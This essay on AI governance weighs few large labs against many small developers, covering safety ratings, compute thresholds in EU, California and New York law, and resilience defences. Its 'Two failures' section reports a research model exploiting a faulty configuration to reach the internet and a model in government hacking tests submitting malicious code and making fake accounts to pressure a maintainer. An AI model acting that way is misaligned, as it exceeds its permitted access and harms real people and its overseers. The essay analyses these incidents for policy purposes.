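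Only the winning team can cause a disaster in this model, so it omits the risk from anyone who later copies or downloads the winning system. Reducing enmity between teams can lower the risk more than reducing the number of teams. With five teams, public information and µ at 1, lowering enmity (e) from 0.5 to 0.1 cuts the risk from 67 to 22 per cent, while reducing the number of teams to two and leaving e at 0.5 cuts it only to 42 per cent.

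### Safety practice at large and small developers

Even if fewer groups would be safer, it matters which ones remain. The latest independent ratings are in the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence the institute collected until 3 June 2026 from public material and a survey of the companies. "Existential safety" here means preparation for the possibility that people lose control of AI altogether.

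| Developer | Overall grade | Score | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

The three companies with the strongest models also got the highest grades, and Mistral, a much smaller French company, came last, which gives some support for concentration. But size explains little in the rest of the table. Z.ai got almost the same score as Alibaba, one of the largest technology companies in China. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, which had built some of the biggest data centres in the industry. Being close to the frontier, or having founders who worry about catastrophe, seems to matter more than having money.

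None of the nine is small by ordinary standards, so the index doesn't show how careful a start-up with twenty employees is. It also gives considerable weight to disclosure, which accounts for ten of the indicators, so a tiny group that took every sensible precaution but published nothing would score badly.

Companies can also withdraw promises they have published. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The institute's reviewers also want OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to overrule its safety advisory group, and could not establish who at Google DeepMind can stop a release without the executives' consent. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*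 (2026) takes the report to mean that the voluntary system has started to erode before governments have built a durable replacement. That four of the largest developers weakened their pledges within a short time makes it hard to argue that large companies will restrain themselves once small ones are kept out of frontier AI.

The claim that large labs are easier to watch is stronger. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that it had begun hosting assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, four outside organisations that examine AI systems. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a secure on-site workspace, discussions with employees, and procedures for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. A team of five people could hardly provide all of this, and no outside body would have the staff to assess hundreds of such teams this way.

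But the assessors are there because the company invited them. Anthropic had also let METR in, and then redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. A large lab is easy to find and visit, so proper inspection is possible but not guaranteed.

Safety work can encourage concentration. eWeek says OpenAI's new monitoring adds 20 per cent to compute use during development, and expects this to make it harder for newcomers to build frontier models. A group with a fixed budget that adopted the same monitoring would have about 83 per cent of its compute left for everything else. OpenAI can raise more money to make up the difference, but a group that can barely afford one training run has to train a smaller model or skip the monitoring.

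### Two failures in 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI stopped training its strongest models because a research model had exploited a faulty configuration to get some access to the internet, according to Reuters (*OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). It was the company's second halt in three months (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026). Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days (Radar Digital, *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*, 2026).

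The other failure happened in July, when the UK's AI Security Institute was testing the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that this caused no real-world harm. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access and tested it without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general-release models, so the result does not show how the public version would behave.

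Both models came from companies at the top of the safety index, so a good grade and a large staff do not guarantee control. But these incidents don't show that large labs fail more often than small ones. We know about them because somebody noticed and reported them. If a few people rented computers for a week and a model did the same thing there, they might never notice, and they would have no particular reason to tell anyone.

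The July incident also counts against a simple version of the argument for oversight. The model came from one of the most closely examined labs in the world, and it went outside its permitted limits while one of the most experienced public bodies in the field was testing it. The institute has since tightened its security, and Anthropic notes that internet access is no longer standard in its tests. An inspector who runs dangerous models needs containment as good as the developer's, and this is another burden that grows with the number of developers to inspect.

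### Whether caution holds ideas back

Large organisations' slowness to approve odd projects does not specifically filter out dangerous ones, although some people value it because a few of those projects might be dangerous. Seagate cancelled its 3.5-inch drive because of a low sales forecast, not because anyone thought it unsafe. A model that can find security flaws in software will easily win approval because programmers will pay for it, but research on controlling AI may not if no customer has asked for it. Konwinski similarly argues that researchers with less money might develop new designs and safety techniques that frontier labs overlook.

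Large companies do sometimes exercise caution for its own sake. Google's handling of chatbots may be the best example, although the company also had commercial reasons to hesitate. Its restraint did not last long after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

A researcher whose project is blocked can also leave and take the idea to a new company, as Seagate's engineers did, and investors have been eager to fund people who leave the large AI labs to start their own. If the idea needs little compute, a large lab's caution delays it only by the time it takes to resign, raise money and hire a few colleagues. The delay could be much longer for an idea that needs a frontier-sized training run, because even the richest of these new labs could afford only a handful of such runs.

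So an incumbent's caution slows development only where something else, at present mainly the price of compute, prevents new labs from catching up. A government that counted on large labs to hold back a dangerous idea would also have to control who could buy compute, or rely on the idea being too expensive for new labs to pursue.

Departures do not always spread recklessness. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because of disagreements over safety, and their company now has the highest safety grade of the nine. But they also added another strong competitor, which in the race model raises the danger when capabilities are public. Whether their departure made the world safer depends on whether Anthropic's example has done more to improve other labs' behaviour than its competition has done to rush them.

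The evidence from 2026 is mixed on that point. When OpenAI announced a pause in some of its work in August, Anthropic argued that its safeguards already prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for a pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that both companies were slowing some releases or offering models first to selected partners, but neither was stopping. Both had, however, joined other labs in signing a public letter in favour of pacing development.

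### One Western project or several

The most extreme form of concentration would put all advanced AI development in the West into a single project. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, writing for the research organisation Forethought, compared this with having several projects. They concluded that nobody should be confident that merging the projects would be good, and their best guess was that it would do more harm than good.

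A merger would end racing between Western companies, but teams within the project might still compete with each other, and regulation could limit the damage from rivalry without a merger. Rivalry also gives companies a reason to examine each other's models for faults, and they may publish safety research or build safer products to look more responsible. Davidson and Hadshar, writing in December 2024, expected these "races to the top" to partly offset the harmful kind. Companies have since weakened some of their pledges, which is evidence that the offset is smaller than one might have hoped.

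Pooling all the West's compute could ease or intensify the race with China. It might increase the American lead, and a country with a long lead can slow down when its systems become dangerous. But China might respond by merging its own projects, trying harder to steal American models, or even blockading Taiwan. And a government that had justified the merger as a way of beating China would find it politically hard to pause, however far ahead it was.

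It is also uncertain whether a merger would improve security. One project would have fewer systems to defend and could call on the government's best protection. But it would be a more tempting target, so attacks might come earlier and be more serious, and a very large project might have as many buildings and employees to protect as several smaller ones. Davidson and Hadshar think a merger is more likely to keep models away from ordinary thieves than from China, which would have the means and a stronger motive to steal them. Theft would increase the number of independent groups, because anyone who steals a model's weights becomes one.

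For Davidson and Hadshar, the deciding concern is that a single project would concentrate power. It would have no Western competitor able and motivated to expose its wrongdoing. It would have less reason to sell its best systems to the public, so everyone else would have weaker AI. It would probably also work more closely with the US government than any one of several projects could, if only because several projects would have to deal with the same president. The two worry that a few people could then seize control permanently, perhaps by giving the AI secret loyalties, which are hidden tendencies to serve particular people that outsiders would be unlikely to discover.

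A government could try to prevent such dangers by limiting the project to training and safety tests and requiring it to share its models with companies that would adapt and sell them. Davidson and Hadshar doubt that these rules would last. A company with competitors has to sell its products to survive, while a monopoly follows such rules only as long as the people in charge want it to.

Davidson and Hadshar say they could change their minds if, for example, only a single project could be secure enough, or if governments will fail to regulate rivalry between several projects. The largest disagreement may be over how likely AI is to escape human control. They put the chance of such a catastrophe below 10 per cent. Someone who puts it at 50 per cent could accept their whole analysis of power and still prefer a merger, provided that it would reduce that risk.

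They also reject the view that a merger is inevitable. Rising training costs will reduce the number of projects, but if the revenue from advanced AI is more than twice the cost of training it, two developers can split the market and both make money. A government could also stop the leader from getting too far ahead by making it sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best model.

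These arguments compare having one project with having several, which is roughly the West's current situation. The argument about power has less force when the choice is between a few large labs and a great many start-ups. Suppose each rival has a 50 per cent chance of detecting and exposing serious misconduct at the leading lab. With five labs, the leader has four rivals, and the chance that at least one exposes it is about 94 per cent. With fifty labs, the chance is practically 100 per cent, an improvement of 6 percentage points. At the beginning of this section, the same increase from five labs to fifty raised the risk of an independent catastrophe from 9.6 to 64 per cent.

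The 50 per cent figure is invented, and rivals that hold the same military contracts or depend on the same investors may all stay silent. Still, the first few competitors provide most of the protection against a monopoly. One can therefore agree with Davidson and Hadshar about a single project and also want to keep fifty projects from having the most dangerous capabilities.

### The case for an open research commons

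In July 2026 Konwinski objected more broadly that a few companies now decide who may work at the frontier. Konwinski's example was an Anthropic policy that allowed the company to quietly make a model's answers worse when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers protested. Konwinski objected less to the policy itself than to Anthropic's assumption that the decision was its to make.

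Distillation helps followers catch up, so a company would try to prevent it whether it wanted to keep a dangerous capability from spreading or to protect its profits. It is hard for outsiders to tell which motive a company has, which is a good reason to want someone else to decide whether distillation should be prevented.

Konwinski takes the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously, and does not want openness regardless of the danger. Konwinski proposes a shared research body that would let scientists work near the frontier, though with less money than the biggest companies have. Konwinski compares it to the early internet, which became open because people such as Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee designed it so that anyone could build on it without permission.

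Konwinski also argues that openness makes technology safer, because safety comes from correcting errors. Medicine and aviation improved when people could challenge one another's assumptions and find mistakes. This is the best answer to the argument that more groups mean more risk, since it implies that p, the risk from each group, falls as more people take part. But for the total risk to stay the same, each of fifty groups would need to be about ten times as safe as each of five, with p at 0.2 per cent instead of 2. Aviation's safety improved by much more than that, but it took several decades and the help of strict regulators, and the industry could learn from crashes because no single crash threatened everyone.

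The commons would not need such a large improvement, because it would add only one group instead of forty-five. Going from five groups to six raises the risk from 9.6 to 11.4 per cent if p is 2 per cent, and discoveries about shared flaws could easily be worth that increase. Konwinski does not specify whether the commons would publish the weights of its strongest models. If it did, everyone who downloaded them would become another independent group, and there would again be fifty groups or far more. A commons that admitted researchers but kept dangerous weights on its own computers would preserve most of the error correction without adding all those groups.

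### The lawsuit over a joint slowdown

One advantage of having only a few labs is that five companies can agree more easily than fifty to vote on releasing a dangerous system, or to pause at the same time so that none falls behind. American competition law may limit such coordination, because it restricts agreements between competitors.

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down. OpenAI's Sam Altman, SpaceXAI's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country, and argue that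 the companies made an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable.

Amodei had foreseen the problem, and the essay asked the US government to mediate between the labs, or at least to issue a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it had to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work.

It is far from clear that four executives made an agreement in the legal sense by endorsing an idea in public. The plaintiffs' underlying objection is harder to dismiss. They object to rivals agreeing that progress should be slower than competition would make it, which is the purpose of a coordinated pause. A slowdown for safety would look much the same to a subscriber as a slowdown to save money on research, and the companies would benefit financially from both if no outsider could undercut them.

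Concentration also poses a problem for its own supporters, because a small number of labs can more easily stop together when they should, but can also more easily act together against everyone else. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, argued that private agreements between the most powerful AI companies should not control safety. But the plaintiffs do not oppose the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Under that position, a few large labs could still coordinate a slowdown if a public authority had approved it.

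## Where oversight should focus

A public authority that wanted to approve or impose a slowdown would first have to decide which developers to watch. Current laws and proposals select them by the compute used to train a model, the size of the developer, what the model can do, who is using the chips, or who has access to a large lab's model. According to Premise 3, the danger will come from a small group with a new and cheap method. One way to compare these criteria is to ask whether each would lead an official to such a group.

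Suppose a 15-person startup in San Francisco has found a disruptive innovation. It trains a model with 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the threshold in California's law, and the model can guide a novice through making a lethal virus. The run takes about 700,000 chip-hours, or 1,000 rented chips for a month, and costs $1.4 million at the prices used earlier. The founders mean no harm. They wanted a laboratory assistant and plan to start selling it in two months, but they have not checked what else it can do.

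### Training compute

The European Union's AI Act has a lower compute threshold than the American laws. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if evidence such as test results or the number of users suggests that it is as capable as those above. It can do this on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists.

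California's SB 53 defines two levels of developer, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model above the compute threshold of 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the final amendments in March 2026, bringing the act close to California's law.

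| Law | Models covered | Who has the full duties | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Above 10^25 FLOP, or designated by the Commission | Every developer, whatever its size | Since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 FLOP | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Above 10^26 FLOP | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | From January 2027 |

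California requires much more of large frontier developers than of others. According to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*, every frontier developer must publish a report with each new model's release date, intended uses and limits on use. Only large developers must add a summary of the catastrophic risks they assessed and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about risks from models they use internally. A company with little revenue that spent $140 million on a training run of 10^26 FLOP would therefore have to publish what the model is for, but not whether it could help someone make a weapon.

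Legislators exempted small developers partly because they saw them as less dangerous. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it supported the exemptions, arguing that startups are less likely to develop powerful models and should not carry unnecessary burdens. Lobbying also played a part. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that New York's bill originally had no revenue test and applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million of compute. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry. The pattern was similar elsewhere. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares frontier AI bills up to June 2026 and finds that the strictest American ones failed, while modest ones that resembled existing industry practice became law.

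California's politicians knew about the gap. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, arguing that it covered only the most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold and gives small developers lighter duties. In the bill's findings, the legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies may one day pose a catastrophic risk and need another law, and a state department must review the definitions every year. SB 53 also sets up a consortium to design CalCompute, a public cloud meant to expand safe and equitable research, according to a California Legislature analysis. If California builds it, small groups will have more compute but still won't have to report what they make with it.

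The startup is not a frontier developer in California or New York, so neither state requires anything of it. A worried employee could write to the Office of Emergency Services, which accepts reports from the public, but the office collects only incidents involving frontier models. If the startup sells its product in Europe, it will have to write technical documentation and summarise its training data, and neither is likely to reveal that the model can help make a virus. The Commission has strong enough powers, since it can demand access to a model and order its withdrawal, but it would probably use them only after the product was on sale and somebody had warned about it.

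A lower threshold of 10^24 FLOP would have covered DeepSeek's V3, but also a great many harmless models. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, tried a more selective approach, with a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for most models and 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequences. V3 learned mostly from text, so it would have escaped that rule too.

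Any fixed threshold also becomes less useful over time. If better algorithms halve the compute needed every year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^24 in 6.6 years, even without a surprising discovery. According to Anthropic's figures, most of the Claude models it released in 2026 are already below 10^26 FLOP, so they would not count as frontier models in California, although the company itself is covered if it has trained even one model that does.

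### The size of the developer

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose regulating certain companies instead of certain models, and suggest choosing those companies by their spending on AI research and development. A regulator could then examine how a company protects its models and what it does with them before release, even if a particular model fell just below a compute threshold.

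Anthropic (2026) combined the two approaches in its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June. The framework would cover a developer that trained models with more than 10^25 FLOP and also either earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The money test would mostly determine which developers are covered, because a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million at the prices above, and a company could pay for 70 of them a year without reaching $1 billion.

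The startup is far too small to be covered by either proposal. Including salaries, it might spend $10 million a year, a hundredth of Anthropic's spending threshold. Even if it succeeded, it wouldn't be covered right away, because a company that first earned $500 million in 2027 would not become a large developer under SB 53 until January 2028.

These rules work well if dangerous capabilities come from sustaining innovation, because the companies they cover would then reach those capabilities first. Exempting startups would add little risk and save them a good deal of paperwork. The exemption is a serious mistake only if premise 3 is true, or if small groups can copy a dangerous capability soon after a large lab reaches it. The second condition is much better supported than the first. Anthropic partly acknowledges this problem in its framework, writing that the compute needed for a dangerous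 model may fall and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense.

### What the model can do

Senator Mark Warner proposed such a threshold in July 2026. His bill, S.5061, covers any model or combination of models that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance on tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health. According to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), a board at the National Institute of Standards and Technology would write and revise the tests. The developer would have to put the model on a public register and give the National Security Agency the means to run it, including its weights, at least 21 days before release.

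The bill clearly covers the startup. If the founders complied, the NSA would have the model within about five weeks of the end of training, and before any customer did. The agency could warn the founders but couldn't block the release, because the bill doesn't require its approval or even that the tests be finished. A developer that refused access would face a fine, after seven days' notice, of at least $100,000 for each day the model was available. A startup with $5 million in the bank could pay the minimum for 50 days. If it published the weights, other people would still have their copies after it went bankrupt.

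A more basic difficulty is that the founders don't know the bill applies to them, because they have tested the model only for laboratory work. Someone would have to make testing cheap and routine for developers who have no reason to suspect their models are dangerous. Suppose developers release 5,000 models a year that are large enough to matter, and five of them are dangerous. If a short automated test flagged all five and wrongly flagged 2 per cent of the others, experts would have about 105 models to examine closely. These numbers are invented, but testing in two stages could make it affordable to apply a rule to developers of every size. The words "could be modified" make the first stage harder, because a dangerous ability may appear only after further training, which a short test doesn't include.

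King & Spalding thought the bill had little chance of passing before the end of the current Congress. The existing federal scheme, Executive Order 14409, lets developers volunteer frontier models for cybersecurity tests up to 30 days before release, but officials are unlikely to invite a startup they don't know about.

Governments can test a published model without the developer's permission. The UK's AI Security Institute measured the hacking skills of Chinese open-weight models this way. If the startup's founders published their model's weights, a government that tested every notable release, whoever made it, would discover the virus problem within days or weeks. It would be too late to recall the weights, but vaccine makers and the police would have some warning.

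### Chips and rented computers

Controls on computing power can apply before training starts, whereas capability tests need a model to test. The United States already restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still use such chips over the internet in other countries' data centres. In response, the United States has required a licence since 19 November 2026 for advanced chips intended for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

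This rule applies based on who the customer is rather than what they are making, so it doesn't affect a startup in San Francisco. A team of fifteen in Shanghai that wanted 1,000 chips for a month would be among the smallest cases it aims to prevent. It may considerably slow Chinese labs that follow the frontier closely, since they need far more chips.

The company that rents out the chips is the only outsider that could learn of the San Francisco project during training. It knows the startup's name and how many chips it is using, but normally not what the chips are computing. The rental wouldn't stand out either, because the world's AI chips could serve about 20,000 customers of this size at once. Biden's executive order required reports on computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second, and 1,000 H100s perform about 10^18, again a hundredth of the threshold.

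A government could lower that figure too and ask cloud companies to report everyone who rents 1,000 chips for a month. It would receive thousands of names, nearly all of them harmless, and would have no reason to pick out this one. If a former employee or some other source gave it a reason, the cloud company could shut the run down in minutes, faster than a court could act. Controlling chips is therefore more useful for stopping a project the government already knows about than for finding one. And if Steven Byrnes is right that a few gaming cards will be enough, the project may not need a cloud company at all.

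### Access to a large lab's model

Now suppose the startup doesn't train a model but pays a large lab for access to its best one, and writes software that directs the model through long tasks, as Physical Superintelligence did to prove its theorem. The product is meant to find weaknesses in factory control systems so that their owners can fix them, but it turns out to be just as good at attacking those systems.

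The law applies to this startup indirectly, through its supplier. All three laws in the table cover the lab, and every request the startup makes passes through the lab's computers. Automated filters can flag the first request to attack a power station, a person can review it the same day, and the lab can suspend the account at once. In the earlier example, nobody outside the company would know anything for months. Warner's bill would also cover the startup directly, because it applies to systems that combine models as well as to single models.

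Oversight through suppliers has weaknesses of its own.

- The requests of an honest security company and a criminal one look much alike, and the lab can see what the software asks for but not what its users do with the answers.
- A customer can divide a task between several labs so that each sees only a harmless part.
- A startup that loses its account can move to a slightly weaker open-weight model, which nobody monitors.
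- The lab has a commercial interest in who gets access, as Konwinski's complaint about Anthropic's secret restrictions on rival developers showed.

Legislators could reduce the second and fourth of these problems. Anthropic's framework proposes official channels through which developers would tell a government agency and each other about attempts to distil their models. Labs could use the same channels to report customers they have cut off for dangerous use, and the agency could check whether they had good grounds. Such reports would also help with some startups that do train their own models. Most programmers now work with an AI assistant, so a lab whose model helped write the training code might see signs of the project. But the lab would be looking at ordinary machine learning code, and would have to know which new method was dangerous.

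### Amodei's proposals for frontier labs

Dario Amodei's case for regulation starts from the number of developers. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that how people build AI matters enormously in a world with "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI". The essay, published on 30 November 2026, suggests five elements for a federal law, which Stanton (2026) sets out in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

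- Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models for risks from biology, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a release, or even a model's training or internal use.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company with roughly the access of an employee.
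- A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement. For example, a much stronger model might have to wait before it could help to build its successors.
- The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) gives the suggested wait as 60 to 90 days. Anthropic already voluntarily waits 14 days, and it postponed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment.

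These rules cover frontier companies and would not affect the 15-person startup. But Amodei's argument for making them compulsory is hard to confine to large firms. Even if most companies behave safely, Amodei writes, "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public. That reasoning underlies premise 5, and it applies to any company able to build a dangerous model. Amodei's earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared the regulation it proposed to that of the Federal Aviation Administration. That agency also certifies two-seat aeroplanes, under simpler rules than those for airliners, and does not exempt manufacturers for having low revenue.

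The waiting period raises the question of whether the rule should also bind a lab's customers. If it binds only the lab, and the lab releases a new model on the day the wait begins, a startup could use that model for AI research for up to three months while the lab could not. If the rule binds everyone, the lab would have to check whether its customers were doing AI research, and access to models would become a point of oversight even if legislators had not planned it.

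Slowing the leaders also gives followers time to catch up. The best open-weight models are only about three months behind, so a 90-day wait could in principle erase most of the lead. The effect would probably be smaller, because followers learn much from the leaders' models and would have less to copy. Amodei wants to combine domestic rules with export controls, limits on China's remote access to data centres, better protection of model weights and action against distillation. Those measures would hinder groups that copy the leaders, but not a startup with its own method.

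### Sacks's charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan obvious "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's leaders shape the rules to suit themselves. In remarks that VandeHei and Allen quote, he wrote that large labs can absorb fixed costs but that the plan "does not work at all" for the many small custom models that businesses use. He is right about fixed costs. If testing and paperwork cost $5 million a year, that would be 0.03 per cent of what Anthropic earned in the third quarter of 2026, but half the imaginary startup's yearly budget.

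Whether startups would have to pay depends on the scope of the law. In October Sacks had attacked a draft bill written by Anthropic that treated models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. He warned that the bill as written would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* adds the argument that leading models take about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times as much. The gap looks smaller from the evidence given earlier, which puts the largest known training run at about fifty times the proposed threshold. But Sacks is right that the threshold would cover more companies over time, because a training run of 10^25 FLOP gets cheaper every year.

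A dollar threshold answers much of this. Under Anthropic's June framework, a startup would be exempt, however much compute it used, until it exceeded either the revenue or the spending threshold. "It's hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold," Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez told WIRED of a $500 million revenue threshold. WIRED thought a few promising startups arguably could, given how much money a competitive model now needs. Safe Superintelligence, for instance, would exceed the framework's spending threshold if it spent its $3 billion in less than three years, but a company with that much money doesn't seem too small to regulate.

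VandeHei and Allen instead reply to Sacks that safety advocates have long worried about small models, especially those anyone can download and customise. This reply doesn't fit well with Anthropic's. Exempting small developers from a law avoids the charge of regulatory capture but leaves their models unexamined. If the law does cover them, it needs duties they can manage. Sacks is right that nobody could place evaluators inside thousands of small companies. That doesn't show whether their models are safe, but it is a reason to give those companies a short test instead.

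The draft bill already included a harm test that could apply to developers of any size. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. A virus made with the startup's model could cause far more harm than that.

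Sacks would prefer to rely on product liability, under which a company pays for the harm its products cause, instead of official approval. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, notes that Europe has already chosen strict liability, with rules that apply from 9 December 2026. Liability covers every seller, so nobody has to find the dangerous ones first. It gives a large lab a strong reason to be careful, but it is a weak deterrent for the startup, which has $5 million and could cause $1 billion of damage. The startup would lose at most half a per cent of what its victims lost. Compulsory insurance might help, since an insurer would want to see test results before setting a price, but private insurers do not usually cover catastrophes that could bankrupt them.

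### Preparing for attacks from any source

Every target considered so far leaves some small groups undiscovered until they release something. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and want protection beyond aligning models and limiting access to them. They call resilience the most neglected defence and think it should become central. Two of them had explained the background to this view in an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. *AI as Normal Technology* treats AI as a powerful but ordinary technology, like electricity, and argues that attempts to stop it spreading are hard to enforce and leave society dependent on a few points of failure.

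Resilience means making an attack harder to carry out and easier to survive. A novice with the startup's model would still have to obtain genetic material, and many companies that make DNA to order already screen those orders. If every seller screened orders, the check would work against users of any model, including one that no regulator had heard of. In cybersecurity, getting fixes to users sooner would leave less time for attacks like GLM-5.3's on Firefox, whether the attacker had an open-weight model, a stolen one or no AI at all.

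The independent-risk formula from the previous section gives a rough estimate of how much defences would help. With fifty groups at 2 per cent each, defences that stop half of all attempts would lower the chance of a catastrophe from 64 to about 40 per cent. Cutting the number of groups to twenty-five has the same effect, but a government can do that only if it can find the groups. If the weights of a dangerous model become public and the number of groups rises to 500, the same defences leave the chance at 99 per cent. Resilience could replace limits on the most dangerous models only if defences stopped far more than half of all attempts and defenders had foreseen the kind of attack in most cases.

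It would also help less with loss of control than with misuse. A vaccine stockpile helps against a virus no matter who designed it, but a model acting against its developer's wishes could look for whatever the defenders had neglected.

Resilience and rules for developers are compatible. The second part of Anthropic's framework aims to build resilience so that attacks are harder to carry out "wherever the capability originates", and Kapoor and colleagues favour a broad set of defences that includes alignment. The two approaches compete mainly for money and political attention. Anthropic notes that disease surveillance, stockpiles and hardened infrastructure take years to build, whereas the imaginary startup needed a month of training and two more months to reach the market.
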